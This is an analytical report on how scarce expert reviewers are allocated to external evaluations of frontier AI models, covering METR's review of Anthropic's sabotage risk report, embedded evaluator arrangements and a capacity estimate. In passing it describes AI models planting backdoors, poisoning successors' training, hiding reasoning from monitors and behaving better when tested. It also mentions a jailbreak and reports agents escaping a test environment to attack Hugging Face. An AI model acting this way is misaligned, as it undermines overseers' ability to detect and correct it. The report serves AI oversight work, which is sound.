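# Allocating scarce expert reviewers to evaluations of frontier AI models

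## What do reviewers of AI evaluations do, and how can they be employed?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Developers, the companies that train them, run evaluations on each new model, which are tests or investigations of what it can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards work. In a review, an independent expert judges whether an evaluation, or a safety claim the developer has based on it, is sound. Some reviewers work for government institutes and others for evaluation firms, meaning any organisations outside the developer that supply evaluations or reviews, including nonprofits.

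Demand for this work is growing. In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House document pledging to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Few people have both the skill and the independence to do this work, so somebody has to decide how to employ them and which reviews they do first.

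### One review from start to finish

In the summer of 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, drafted a report on sabotage risk, the risk that a model acting on its own and against its makers' intentions contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) presents the work as practice. Anthropic's safety policy would require a full written case of this kind once a model passed a capability threshold that none had then reached, and the company wanted to try out both the writing and the reviewing beforehand.

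The report dealt mainly with Claude Opus 4. It examined nine routes to disaster, including the model planting backdoors in code and poisoning the training data of later models. It also relied on three general claims: that Opus 4 is unreliable at complex tasks that take more than tens of minutes, cannot reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks, and probably has no stable dangerous goals. The report concluded that the risk was very low, though not negligible.

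METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, officially began reviewing Anthropic's sabotage risk report on 20 August 2025. The appendix to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the process. A small team read the report both with and without the passages that Anthropic meant to withhold from the public. The team also read a draft review by an internal Anthropic team, samples of data from Anthropic's earlier tests for misaligned behaviour, and the internal evidence Anthropic had used to determine that Opus 4 was below one of its autonomy thresholds. Anthropic also let METR talk to Apollo Research, another evaluation firm, about what Apollo had observed in an early version of the model.

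METR then sent Anthropic a checklist of the assumptions its verdict would depend on, and asked the company to confirm or deny each one with a short explanation. One assumption was that Anthropic had not penalised the model in training for writing deceptive plans in its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem. A model that has learned not to write such plans down might still act on them, and anyone monitoring the text would miss them.

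After reading the answers, METR asked for more detail on five points:

- how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors
- a "deceptive AI" persona that had appeared in early versions of the model
- how Anthropic had calculated the growth in effective computing power from one model to the next
- how much training pressure had fallen on the chain of thought
- whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it

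When asked about training pressure, Anthropic first answered that it was negligible. METR asked Anthropic to look again, and Anthropic found evidence that its answer might be wrong and revised parts of the report.

METR also wanted to compare the written answers with what employees believed to be true. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers, and METR could privately contact them and other employees to arrange one-to-one interviews, provided the interviewees had not seen the company's answers. By the time it published, METR had interviewed only one person and had noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

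METR agreed with 14 of the 16 claims it graded and mostly agreed with the other two. Its main objection was that Anthropic's evaluations might miss misaligned reasoning that Opus 4 did "instinctually", without spelling it out. METR thought such reasoning unlikely, partly because the model's capabilities were so limited. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones, because Anthropic fixed many of the problems in the meantime, though METR also added some new ones. METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, so Anthropic read the review before publication, but it asked for no changes.

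A single interview offers little protection against a company that wants to mislead its reviewers, and METR could not directly verify the computing figures. The review is therefore better evidence that Anthropic's argument is coherent given the information supplied than that the information was complete. Even so, the review took almost ten weeks from its official start to publication, and Bowman and colleagues thought more time could have let the two sides settle some of their remaining disagreements.

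METR's *Updates* page lists four further reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between March and November 2026. For the March review, of a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) asked the company more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) published its May review, of a section on automated research, and then updated it to cover changes that Anthropic was planning to make, which shows that changes to a risk report can require more of its reviewers' time.

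### Three jobs that need different people

METR's team spent its time judging an argument. It used its existing measurements of Claude models, and it dropped the idea of testing Anthropic's monitors on a METR dataset because the dataset's behaviours did not closely match those the monitors were meant to catch.

Running tests is a different job from reviewing them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a guide to practice among the forum's member developers, describes outside testers who either repeat the developer's own evaluation, with the same prompts and scoring, or use their own methods. Repetition can expose simple mistakes in the original set-up, hidden bias in the scoring rules, and results that change when a prompt is reworded slightly. Testers must be good at elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can, because an unskilled tester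 can make a dangerous model look harmless.

Judging whether results support a safety claim takes less computing power and more scepticism. The reviewer checks whether a test measures what the developer thinks it measures, and whether the conclusion follows from the result. The Frontier Model Forum lists some common mistakes developers make, such as treating a lack of evidence for a danger as evidence of safety, or assuming that attackers will miss a simple trick.

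Sometimes judging is the only practical option. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it retrained the model to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few organisations outside the large developers have the equipment to repeat such an experiment. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company instead had outside assessors examine its methods and results over several weeks, adopted some of their recommendations and explained why it rejected others. However, a reviewer who only reads cannot catch an error that shows up only when somebody runs the test.

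These reviews also differ in the standard they apply. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, a 2025 paper, distinguishes compliance reviews from adequacy reviews. A compliance review checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework, so a developer with a weak framework can still pass. An adequacy review checks whether the framework and its use are good enough to contain the risk.

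Specialist questions in biology or cyber security need a different reviewer, one with expertise in the field. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI gave a panel of biology experts a version of the model that refuses no request. The experts worked through their own scenarios and scored how much the model would help someone with their expertise, compared with a novice. An engineer could have run those sessions but could not have judged whether the model was helping with a step that holds novices back or only giving a textbook summary. Cyber security experts make a similar judgement when they decide whether a hacking exercise tests real offensive ability or only skill at puzzles.

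One person rarely covers all of this. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) therefore propose a lead auditor who takes responsibility for the whole job and brings in specialist subcontractors where the lead's organisation lacks the knowledge.

### What makes a reviewer qualified

Reviewers' jobs require both technical skill and domain knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum says experts with both strong elicitation skills and deep knowledge of a risk area are scarce.

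Independence is harder to define. A conflict of interest is a tie that could bias a reviewer, such as shares in the developer, past employment there, or the hope of future work. Many people who understand frontier models own shares in the companies that build them, and Brundage and colleagues worry that banning them all would leave too few auditors. As a compromise, they propose that lead auditors hold no direct stake in the company under audit and that everyone else on the team disclose any stake. A recent employee of the developer could still help as a subcontractor with a narrow technical task. This seems sensible for a small field, but it relies heavily on the lead auditor to notice when a subcontractor's judgement is biased.

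Reviewers also handle secrets, so a developer has to trust both the reviewer and the security of their institution's computers. Anthropic at first shared its draft with only a few METR staff, and later let them discuss it with the rest of METR's core staff. This caution is reasonable. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

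The last qualification is judgement about how tests mislead, and METR's review has several examples. Anthropic had cited how easily users can trick Opus 4 into breaking its rules as a sign that the model could not carry out complex plans. METR replied that gullibility is barely any evidence about competence. Anthropic had also pointed to trials in which auditors found a fault that researchers had planted in a model. METR thought the fault was so broad and so easy to trigger that finding it showed little about whether the same auditors would catch a subtle one. A model may also behave well because it can tell that it is being tested. Reviewers don't need a laboratory to raise these objections, but they do need close experience with many evaluations to think of them.

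### Two contracts

Two agreements stand behind every outside review, and people often run them together.

The institution that assigns a review can employ the reviewer on salary or by contract. A salaried reviewer is a permanent employee of an evaluation firm or public institute and is paid whether or not a review is under way. A contracted reviewer is hired for one job, or a set number of days, with no promise of more work.

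The institution makes its own agreement with the developer, which sets who pays, what the reviewers may see and what they may publish. Terms differ widely. Under a developer-pays arrangement, the reviewed company pays the evaluation firm directly. OpenAI offers payment to all its outside assessors, though some decline it, and never makes it depend on the result. OpenAI also reviews their publications before approving them. METR does not accept compensation for its work with developers, according to its *Featured Research* page, but Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and tokens, the units companies use to measure model usage. Under pooled funding, several companies or a government pay into a common fund that pays for reviews.

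This agreement should also cover how long evaluators get and whether they can publish. NPR found that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risk, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate the Astra model but received four. Several evaluation organisations have adopted a standard that puts the time often needed at 20 or more. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes three tiers of access at Anthropic. Evaluators in the lowest tier need the company's permission to publish, while those in the two higher tiers do not.

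Either form of employment can go with either source of money:

| | The developer pays the institution | Somebody else pays the institution |
|---|---|---|
| Salaried reviewer | An employee of an evaluation firm that accepts OpenAI's payment | An employee of METR |
| Contracted reviewer | A virologist whom that firm hires for a single review | A virologist whom a government institute hires for 30 days |

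The bottom row is hypothetical, but neither contract rules it out. The table matters because a remedy for one contract may not change the other. If an evaluation firm that depends on fees from a single developer moves its reviewers from day rates to salaries, they may worry less about next month's rent, but their salaries still depend on that developer's goodwill.

Embedded reviewers are outside reviewers who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. They do not need their own row because the term describes where they work and what they can see. The six people described in CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* have Anthropic's hardware and office space but remain METR employees. An institution could equally embed someone on a three-month contract.

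### Four yardsticks

Salaried and contracted reviewers can differ in cost, capacity, quality and incentives. Cost is what an institution spends per finished review. It depends on utilisation, the share of a reviewer's paid working time that goes into reviews, because a salaried reviewer is paid the same in quiet and busy months. Capacity is the number of reviews the pool can finish in a given period. The pool is all the salaried and contracted reviewers an organiser can assign.

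Quality depends mainly on whether the reviewer's judgement was right. Outsiders can seldom tell, because the evidence is confidential and the absence of a catastrophe is only weak evidence that the reviewer was right. An organiser can commission a back-check, a second independent review of a sample of finished reviews, but this takes time from the same scarce experts. Incentives are what reviewers and their firms stand to gain or lose from a harsh verdict, including the next job and continued access to models.

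Nobody appears to have run a controlled comparison of salaried and contracted reviewers in AI evaluation. Much of the evidence on these four points therefore comes from other professions, or from models whose conclusions are only as reliable as their assumptions.

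## How short is the supply of qualified reviewers?

Existing organisations can probably give every major new model a short outside review, but they could not keep several teams of reviewers inside every developer year-round. The severity of the shortage therefore depends mainly on how thorough people want the reviews to be.

### How many reviewers there are

METR is the evaluation firm whose staff is easiest to count. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, a reprint of a New York Times article from April 2026, describes it as a 30-person nonprofit. By the summer it had around 35 employees, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, which relays a Business Insider interview with METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes. In October, CNBC (2026) reported that METR had fewer than 50 full-time staff.

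Only some of these people could review a safety claim. METR's *About* page listed 25 technical staff and seven operations staff in late November 2026. Eight of the 25 had just contributed to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which tested public models on abilities that matter for AI research. Reviewers need measurements like these, but making them leaves staff less time to check developers' claims. The six METR researchers embedded at Anthropic may make up as much as another quarter of the listed technical staff, though some of them may also have worked on the study.

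The rest of the pool works at Apollo Research, SecureBio, the research nonprofit Transluce, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), among others. Apollo committed six people to a four-month assessment at OpenAI in November 2026 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Staff at these organisations also do research and build tests, so a total headcount would overstate the number of reviewers.

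The usable pool is even smaller for any one developer, because some reviewers have ties to it. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the attack is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. Curi also reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluation groups too close to the top companies. AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small and that people from frontier developers are well suited to the work.

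Strict rules about reviewers' ties to developers, such as a ban on owning shares in them, would reduce the supply of qualified reviewers. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors, in either direction. For example, an Anthropic employee left for METR in 2026. A one-year cooling-off period would bar that person from reviewing Anthropic until 2027, even though they presumably know Anthropic's systems better than most METR staff do.

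### Money has grown faster than staff

In its *November 2025 progress report*, METR asked donors for about $15 million for 2026, split evenly among its three main lines of work. By August 2026 it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. CNBC reported that its contributions in 2024 totaled $13.6 million. The figures are not strictly comparable, since donors may spread a commitment over several years, but METR's staff has clearly not grown nearly as fast as its funding.

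Barnes says a shortage of people limits METR. In 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of the Business Insider interview, she says she would ideally make the team many times larger and could already raise the money. The head of a nonprofit has little reason to play down her need for donations, so this is fairly strong evidence about METR. Other evaluators still lack money. In Axios's *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, says a harder cyber security test would require his team to buy unpublished software flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each.

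One organisation's headcount can rise without increasing the total number of reviewers. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, mentions new researchers from leading PhD programmes, but also infrastructure contractors who already worked for METR and moved into full-time jobs.

Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator, grew from eight employees to roughly 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August, according to CNBC. This shows that an evaluation company can recruit quickly, but Vals AI builds benchmarks of how well models perform industry-specific tasks. People who can do that may not be able to judge whether a developer has ruled out sabotage.

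Large consultancies could add people faster. Anthropic plans to embed staff from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. The defence contractor Booz Allen already evaluates AI systems for clients. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with tiered certificates, which could help developers decide which newcomers to trust with narrower jobs. However, the obvious people to examine the candidates are the existing reviewers.

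### Do developers' salaries draw reviewers away?

Low salaries may contribute to the shortage of reviewers, but the evidence is thin. METR describes its base salaries as competitive with those of top AI developers, and Business Standard reports that it has advertised salaries of up to $503,000. If METR still cannot find enough people, low salaries are unlikely to be the whole explanation. However, developers can also give employees shares that may become very valuable, which a nonprofit cannot do.

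The Anthropic employee who joined METR moved in the opposite direction, from an AI developer to an evaluator. That is only one case, and nobody seems to have published a count of moves in either direction.

Developers can also hire a whole team of independent specialists at once by acquiring their company. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz relays. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down.

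### What developers and governments ask for

Developers release models often. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, then GPT-5.6 Sol, then Astra in September. Developers also publish risk reports regularly, and a single report can require several reviews. METR reviewed one section of Anthropic's August report in October and another in November.

Incidents add work that can't be scheduled in advance. Curi reports that OpenAI disclosed six new incidents in September 2026 and proposed a voluntary public reporting system in which outside auditors would take part in the more complex cases.

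METR's published work gives an idea of how much one firm can do. Between March and early November 2026, it published at least ten reviews, evaluations, investigations and tests of safeguards. Six concerned Anthropic and three concerned OpenAI. Another, METR's first *Frontier Risk Report*, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

Governments have added or proposed further demand, though few of their measures fix a number of reviews:

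| Measure | What it provides for | Status | Must the reviewer be external? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Outside evaluation of models that pose systemic risks, with exceptions | Published July 2025; voluntary to sign | Yes, unless an exception applies |
| California SB 813 | Standards for "independent verification organizations" that employ evaluators | Signed September 2026 | Yes |
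| California AB 1405 | A state registry of AI auditors | Signed September 2026 | The registry is for independent auditors |
| White House Accord | Work with an outside auditor or evaluator on safety practices | Signed September 2026; voluntary | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations under federal law | Introduced in Congress July 2026 | Yes |

A shortage of qualified reviewers can reduce the number of outside reviews the EU code requires. A company that signs the code need not use an outside evaluator if it searches early and finds nobody qualified, for example after keeping a public call open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

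California could create far more work for reviewers than a registry does if it requires developers of the most powerful systems to accept embedded evaluators. Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend in November 2026 whether the state should do so, and whether it should set standards for an adequate audit, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

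More legal duties could produce many short reviews rather than deeper ones. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations are more likely to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only because a law requires it.

Brundage and colleagues, by contrast, recommend deeper and more frequent audits, which would take up more of reviewers' time. They define four levels of assurance and recommend the lowest, which matches the best current practice, as a baseline for frontier AI. They recommend that the leading developers move soon to the second level, at which auditors see more confidential information and rely less on what the company tells them. They also want major releases and serious incidents to trigger new reviews, because an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as a system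 changes.

### A rough calculation

A reviewer-month is one person working full-time on reviews for a month. A few recent jobs give a sense of scale:

- One METR employee spent three weeks testing Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents, which is about 0.7 reviewer-months.
- A METR employee and an employee of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent three weeks on a similar test at OpenAI, or about 1.4 reviewer-months.
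- Two METR employees and a contractor investigated the Hugging Face attack. They had at most about six weeks, so the job took no more than about 4 reviewer-months.
- Apollo's six people will spend four months at OpenAI. If they work full-time, that is 24 reviewer-months.

Apollo's assessment is thus more than 30 times the size of the smallest job.

To estimate yearly demand, we assume that five developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI) each release five major models a year, and that two reviewers spend a month on each release. We assume that each developer also publishes two risk reports a year and that four people spend 11 weeks on each, the time METR took to investigate one of Anthropic's claims about automated research. Finally, we assume that each developer has two tests of its monitoring systems and two embedded assessments the size of Apollo's, and that the industry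 has ten incidents a year.

| Work | Jobs a year | Reviewer-months per job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews of new models | 25 | 2 | 50 |
| Reviews of risk reports | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Tests of monitoring systems | 10 | 1.4 | 14 |
| Incident investigations | 10 | 4 | 40 |
| Embedded assessments | 10 | 24 | 240 |
| **All work** | | | **444** |

If the independent organisations have 200 technical staff in total, who spend a fifth of their time on reviews and work ten months a year after holidays, illness and training, supply is 200 × 0.2 × 10 = 400 reviewer-months a year. METR's list accounts for 25 of the 200 staff, and the other 175 are a guess.

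The result is a shortage of 44 reviewer-months, which is too small to mean much given such rough inputs. It is more useful to change one assumption at a time and see how far the balance moves:

| Assumption | Lower value | Balance | Higher value | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded work at each developer | None | +196 | Four teams of six, all year | −1,004 |
| Share of staff time spent on reviews | 10% | −244 | 40% | +356 |
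| Technical staff in the pool | 100 | −244 | 300 | +156 |
| Reviewers per risk report | 2 | +6 | 6 | −94 |
| Major releases per developer | 2 | −14 | 10 | −94 |
| Incidents a year | 5 | −24 | 20 | −84 |

The amount of embedded work affects whether there are enough reviewers far more than anything else. The pool has about twice the capacity it needs if there is no embedded work, but less than a third of what it needs if every developer has four embedded teams all year. Four teams is an extreme assumption but not an absurd one, because OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November 2026, and more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter suggesting that developers give several evaluation groups the same access as their own safety employees.

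Faster releases would add little to the demand for reviewers. If every developer doubled its releases to ten a year, demand would rise by 50 reviewer-months, or about two assessments of Apollo's size. The increase would be larger if every release needed a deep review.

An organisation can change the second factor, the share of time spent on reviews, without hiring anybody. For example, METR could move researchers from measuring capabilities to reviewing risk reports, but it would then have fewer measurements of its own to compare with a developer's claims.

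The calculation also assumes that any reviewer can do any job, but many jobs need a specialist, and a civil servant at the UK institute may not be allowed to work for a private client. Even if reviewers had spare time overall, there could still be nobody available for a particular job.

### Is the bottleneck people or access?

In a public exchange in 2024, an Anthropic employee wrote that no outside organisation could currently carry out a strong audit of the company, which would mean Anthropic could hardly be blamed for not commissioning one. METR's side accepted that METR had limited capacity and could not promise thorough evaluations at short notice for every leading developer. But it thought developers' reluctance to share access and information was the bigger constraint, especially for work that needs little staff time, such as commenting on a draft safety policy or placing one METR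 employee inside a company to observe.

The two sides could both have been right, because they had different jobs in mind. A full audit needs a large team, which nobody had, while commenting on a draft policy needs a few people and a company willing to show them the draft.

Access has since improved, at least at two developers. Anthropic gave METR 11 weeks to examine the company's claim that its models had not yet sped up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR saw internal test scores and data on how Anthropic trains its models, and interviewed the people who build them. METR's access was restricted, but Anthropic shared much more than METR had expected.

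On 5 November 2026, METR's best estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Rodriguez gives a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a member of METR's technical staff, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Part of the evidence came from internal models that the public had never seen. A short review from outside could not have included those models, which is a good argument for deep reviews despite the resources they take.

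OpenAI followed on 16 November by reaching agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within the access OpenAI has agreed to give, which includes samples from the run and records from OpenAI's monitoring systems. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but points out that they provide less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. If so, not every embedded team adds to the number of independent reviews.

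These two companies now give reviewers enough access to occupy much of the small pool of qualified people, so the shortage of reviewers limits their evaluations more than it did during the 2024 dispute.

Reviewers' access to a model still limits how much they can do. Some testers told Axios in July 2026 that they now get days with a model before release, down from weeks. Researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers and soon reach its usage limit. Hiring a second tester helps little if both have to wait for the same connection.

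A lack of expertise is not always what limits evaluations, either. In April 2026, the UK's AISI needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak (a technique that gets round a model's safeguards on many kinds of request) for GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not properly test the final safeguards, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). A shortage of experts seems an unlikely reason, since six hours had been enough the first time.

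Reviewers may also learn less from a developer's employees than an agreement suggests. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, embedded reviewers will learn less from their interviews, however many reviewers there are.

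At other developers, access may still limit reviews more than the supply of reviewers does. Google and Meta gave METR access to internal models for the *Frontier Risk Report*, but METR's list of published work for 2026 includes no separate review of Google, Meta or SpaceXAI. More reviewers would not change that unless those companies also gave them access.

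## How are reviews of frontier models staffed today?

Salaried employees of evaluation firms carry out most of the outside reviews whose staffing is public, usually in teams of one to six people. Some reviews last three weeks and others four months or more. Each developer negotiates separately with each firm over what the reviewers may see and publish, so these terms also vary widely.

### Why reviewers moved inside developers

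OpenAI has let outside teams test early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. For GPT-5, it arranged for teams to use their own methods to test the model for deception and for its ability to complete long tasks unsupervised, plan laboratory experiments and carry out offensive hacking. However, a team with access only to the model cannot see how the company uses it.

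Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside evaluators need to be embedded in AI companies. Until recently, outside testers often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. By then a misaligned model could already have done damage inside the company, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Much of the danger also depends on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model and how staff react to an alarm. In addition, a model may recognise a test and behave better during it. Apollo says that tests of the final version could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development.

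Apollo published this while preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in the conclusion. Its first two points still seem right, since nobody can inspect a company's monitoring from outside. The third is a weaker argument for embedding because a model may recognise an embedded reviewer's test too, although the reviewer can also look at records of how the model behaved in ordinary use.

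In early 2026, METR tried a broader kind of access that let it examine four developers at once. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the developers each let it read the raw chain of thought of their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public version. It designed the exercise to be repeated regularly, whether or not a company is about to release a model.

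The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised employee-level access in September 2026, but the two companies have carried out that promise very differently.

### METR's six people at Anthropic

Anthropic announced an arrangement with METR on 15 October 2026. Under it, six METR employees have roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. UA.News reports that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the six as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks.

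Customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models remain off limits. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic withholds the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies and it fears leaks. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. This exception could matter a great deal if a new architecture let a model do more of its reasoning outside the readable chain of thought, because reviewers would need to know about the change before they could judge whether Anthropic's monitors still worked.

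METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto publication. Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories that the two agreed in advance. If METR thinks a redaction is excessive, it can say so publicly without revealing what was removed. METR also promised to describe the scope, access and limits of the work in its report, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

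METR had to negotiate these terms. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they worried about trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before the announcement, METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and be open about any redactions or limits on access.

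#### The information barrier

The six work behind an information barrier. Clubic reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work. The barrier protects Anthropic's secrets and probably makes it easier for METR to work for Anthropic and OpenAI at the same time.

It also makes the six harder to use as part of a larger pool. If the embedded team has seen evidence that contradicts a chapter of Anthropic's next risk report, it cannot simply pass that evidence to the METR colleague reviewing the chapter. METR also cannot ask a colleague outside the barrier to check the team's reasoning, or to fill in for two weeks when somebody falls ill. An organiser should therefore treat people assigned to such a team as unavailable for anything else, and should include from the start every specialist the team is likely to need.

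#### Is a team of six enough?

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks because a bank understands its own risks better than any outsider. It admits the comparison is imperfect. One large difference is that Anthropic chose METR, while banks do not choose their examiners.

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier developer like Anthropic, while large banks get teams of resident examiners and rotating staff. The six will receive as many documents as employees do, and he expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with them. He wants Anthropic to add embedded reviewers as its models become more capable.

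Krell gives no figures and draws on his experience of security audits, but METR spent 11 weeks on a single claim about automated research, which supports his view. Six people can investigate a few such claims thoroughly in a year, and METR's findings will be most useful if it states which claims it did not investigate.

### Anthropic's three tiers, and SecureBio's review

METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing:

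| Tier | What evaluators can see | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Second | More information | Their findings, without approval; Anthropic can redact, and they can dispute the redactions publicly |
| Third | Nearly what an employee can see | Much the same as in the second tier |

At the second tier, Anthropic gives up the power to stop publication, so the step up from the first tier matters most to readers outside the company. Moving to the third tier changes what evaluators can discover but hardly affects what they can say.

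Anthropic also sets out four requirements for evaluators. They need deep expertise, including in how an evaluation can go wrong, for example when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. They must be independent, owning no shares in the company and not relying on it financially or operationally. They also need access that extends to training and safeguards, and the freedom to publish. First-tier evaluators aren't free to publish, so their reviews fall short of Anthropic's standard. Operational independence is hard to achieve because no evaluator can do this work without the developer's cooperation.

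SecureBio, which is in the first tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. It has already published a pilot review of the previous report. This is a sensible use of scarce specialists because SecureBio's biologists can concentrate on one chapter while METR, which reviewed the sections on misalignment and automated research, covers the subjects it knows best.

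The terms of SecureBio's review are less satisfactory. SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval for what it publishes, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review. Anthropic will therefore already know how critical the review was when it decides.

Anthropic's planned work with Faculty covers model evaluations, adversarial testing and assessments of whether models behave as intended. Anthropic is also in talks with others, including Hugging Face. These partnerships are at an early stage.

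### OpenAI's agreements with four firms

OpenAI presented its November agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first phase of a longer programme, which also supports its commitments under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Each firm has its own assignment:

| Firm | What it will examine | Who will learn the results |
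|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or controls | The public, through two reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI has promised public reporting from the programme |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of alignment after the main training | As for METR |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly OpenAI's researchers, with some published findings |

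OpenAI and METR have also reached a preliminary agreement on another test of OpenAI's monitoring systems, Mowshowitz notes.

#### What Apollo can see

The terms of Apollo's agreement are the best known. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out four questions for its team of six: whether training gives models an incentive to subvert their controls, whether tests can provoke them to do so, whether they do so when OpenAI's staff use them, and whether anyone monitoring their reasoning could tell.

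Reinforcement learning could accidentally reward a model for hiding mistakes from whoever checks its work. To look for this, Apollo can read relevant code and training data, along with the model's reasoning and the rewards it received. Apollo can also question versions of the model that OpenAI saved partway through training. If the model became more deceptive between two of these versions, that would suggest which part of the training to investigate.

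Apollo's access to OpenAI covers only the claims, models and periods that the two have agreed on, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI can withhold material if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it makes the company look bad.

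OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak with, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. In METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, by contrast, METR could contact employees privately. Employees are much less likely to share damaging information if the company must hear about the conversation first.

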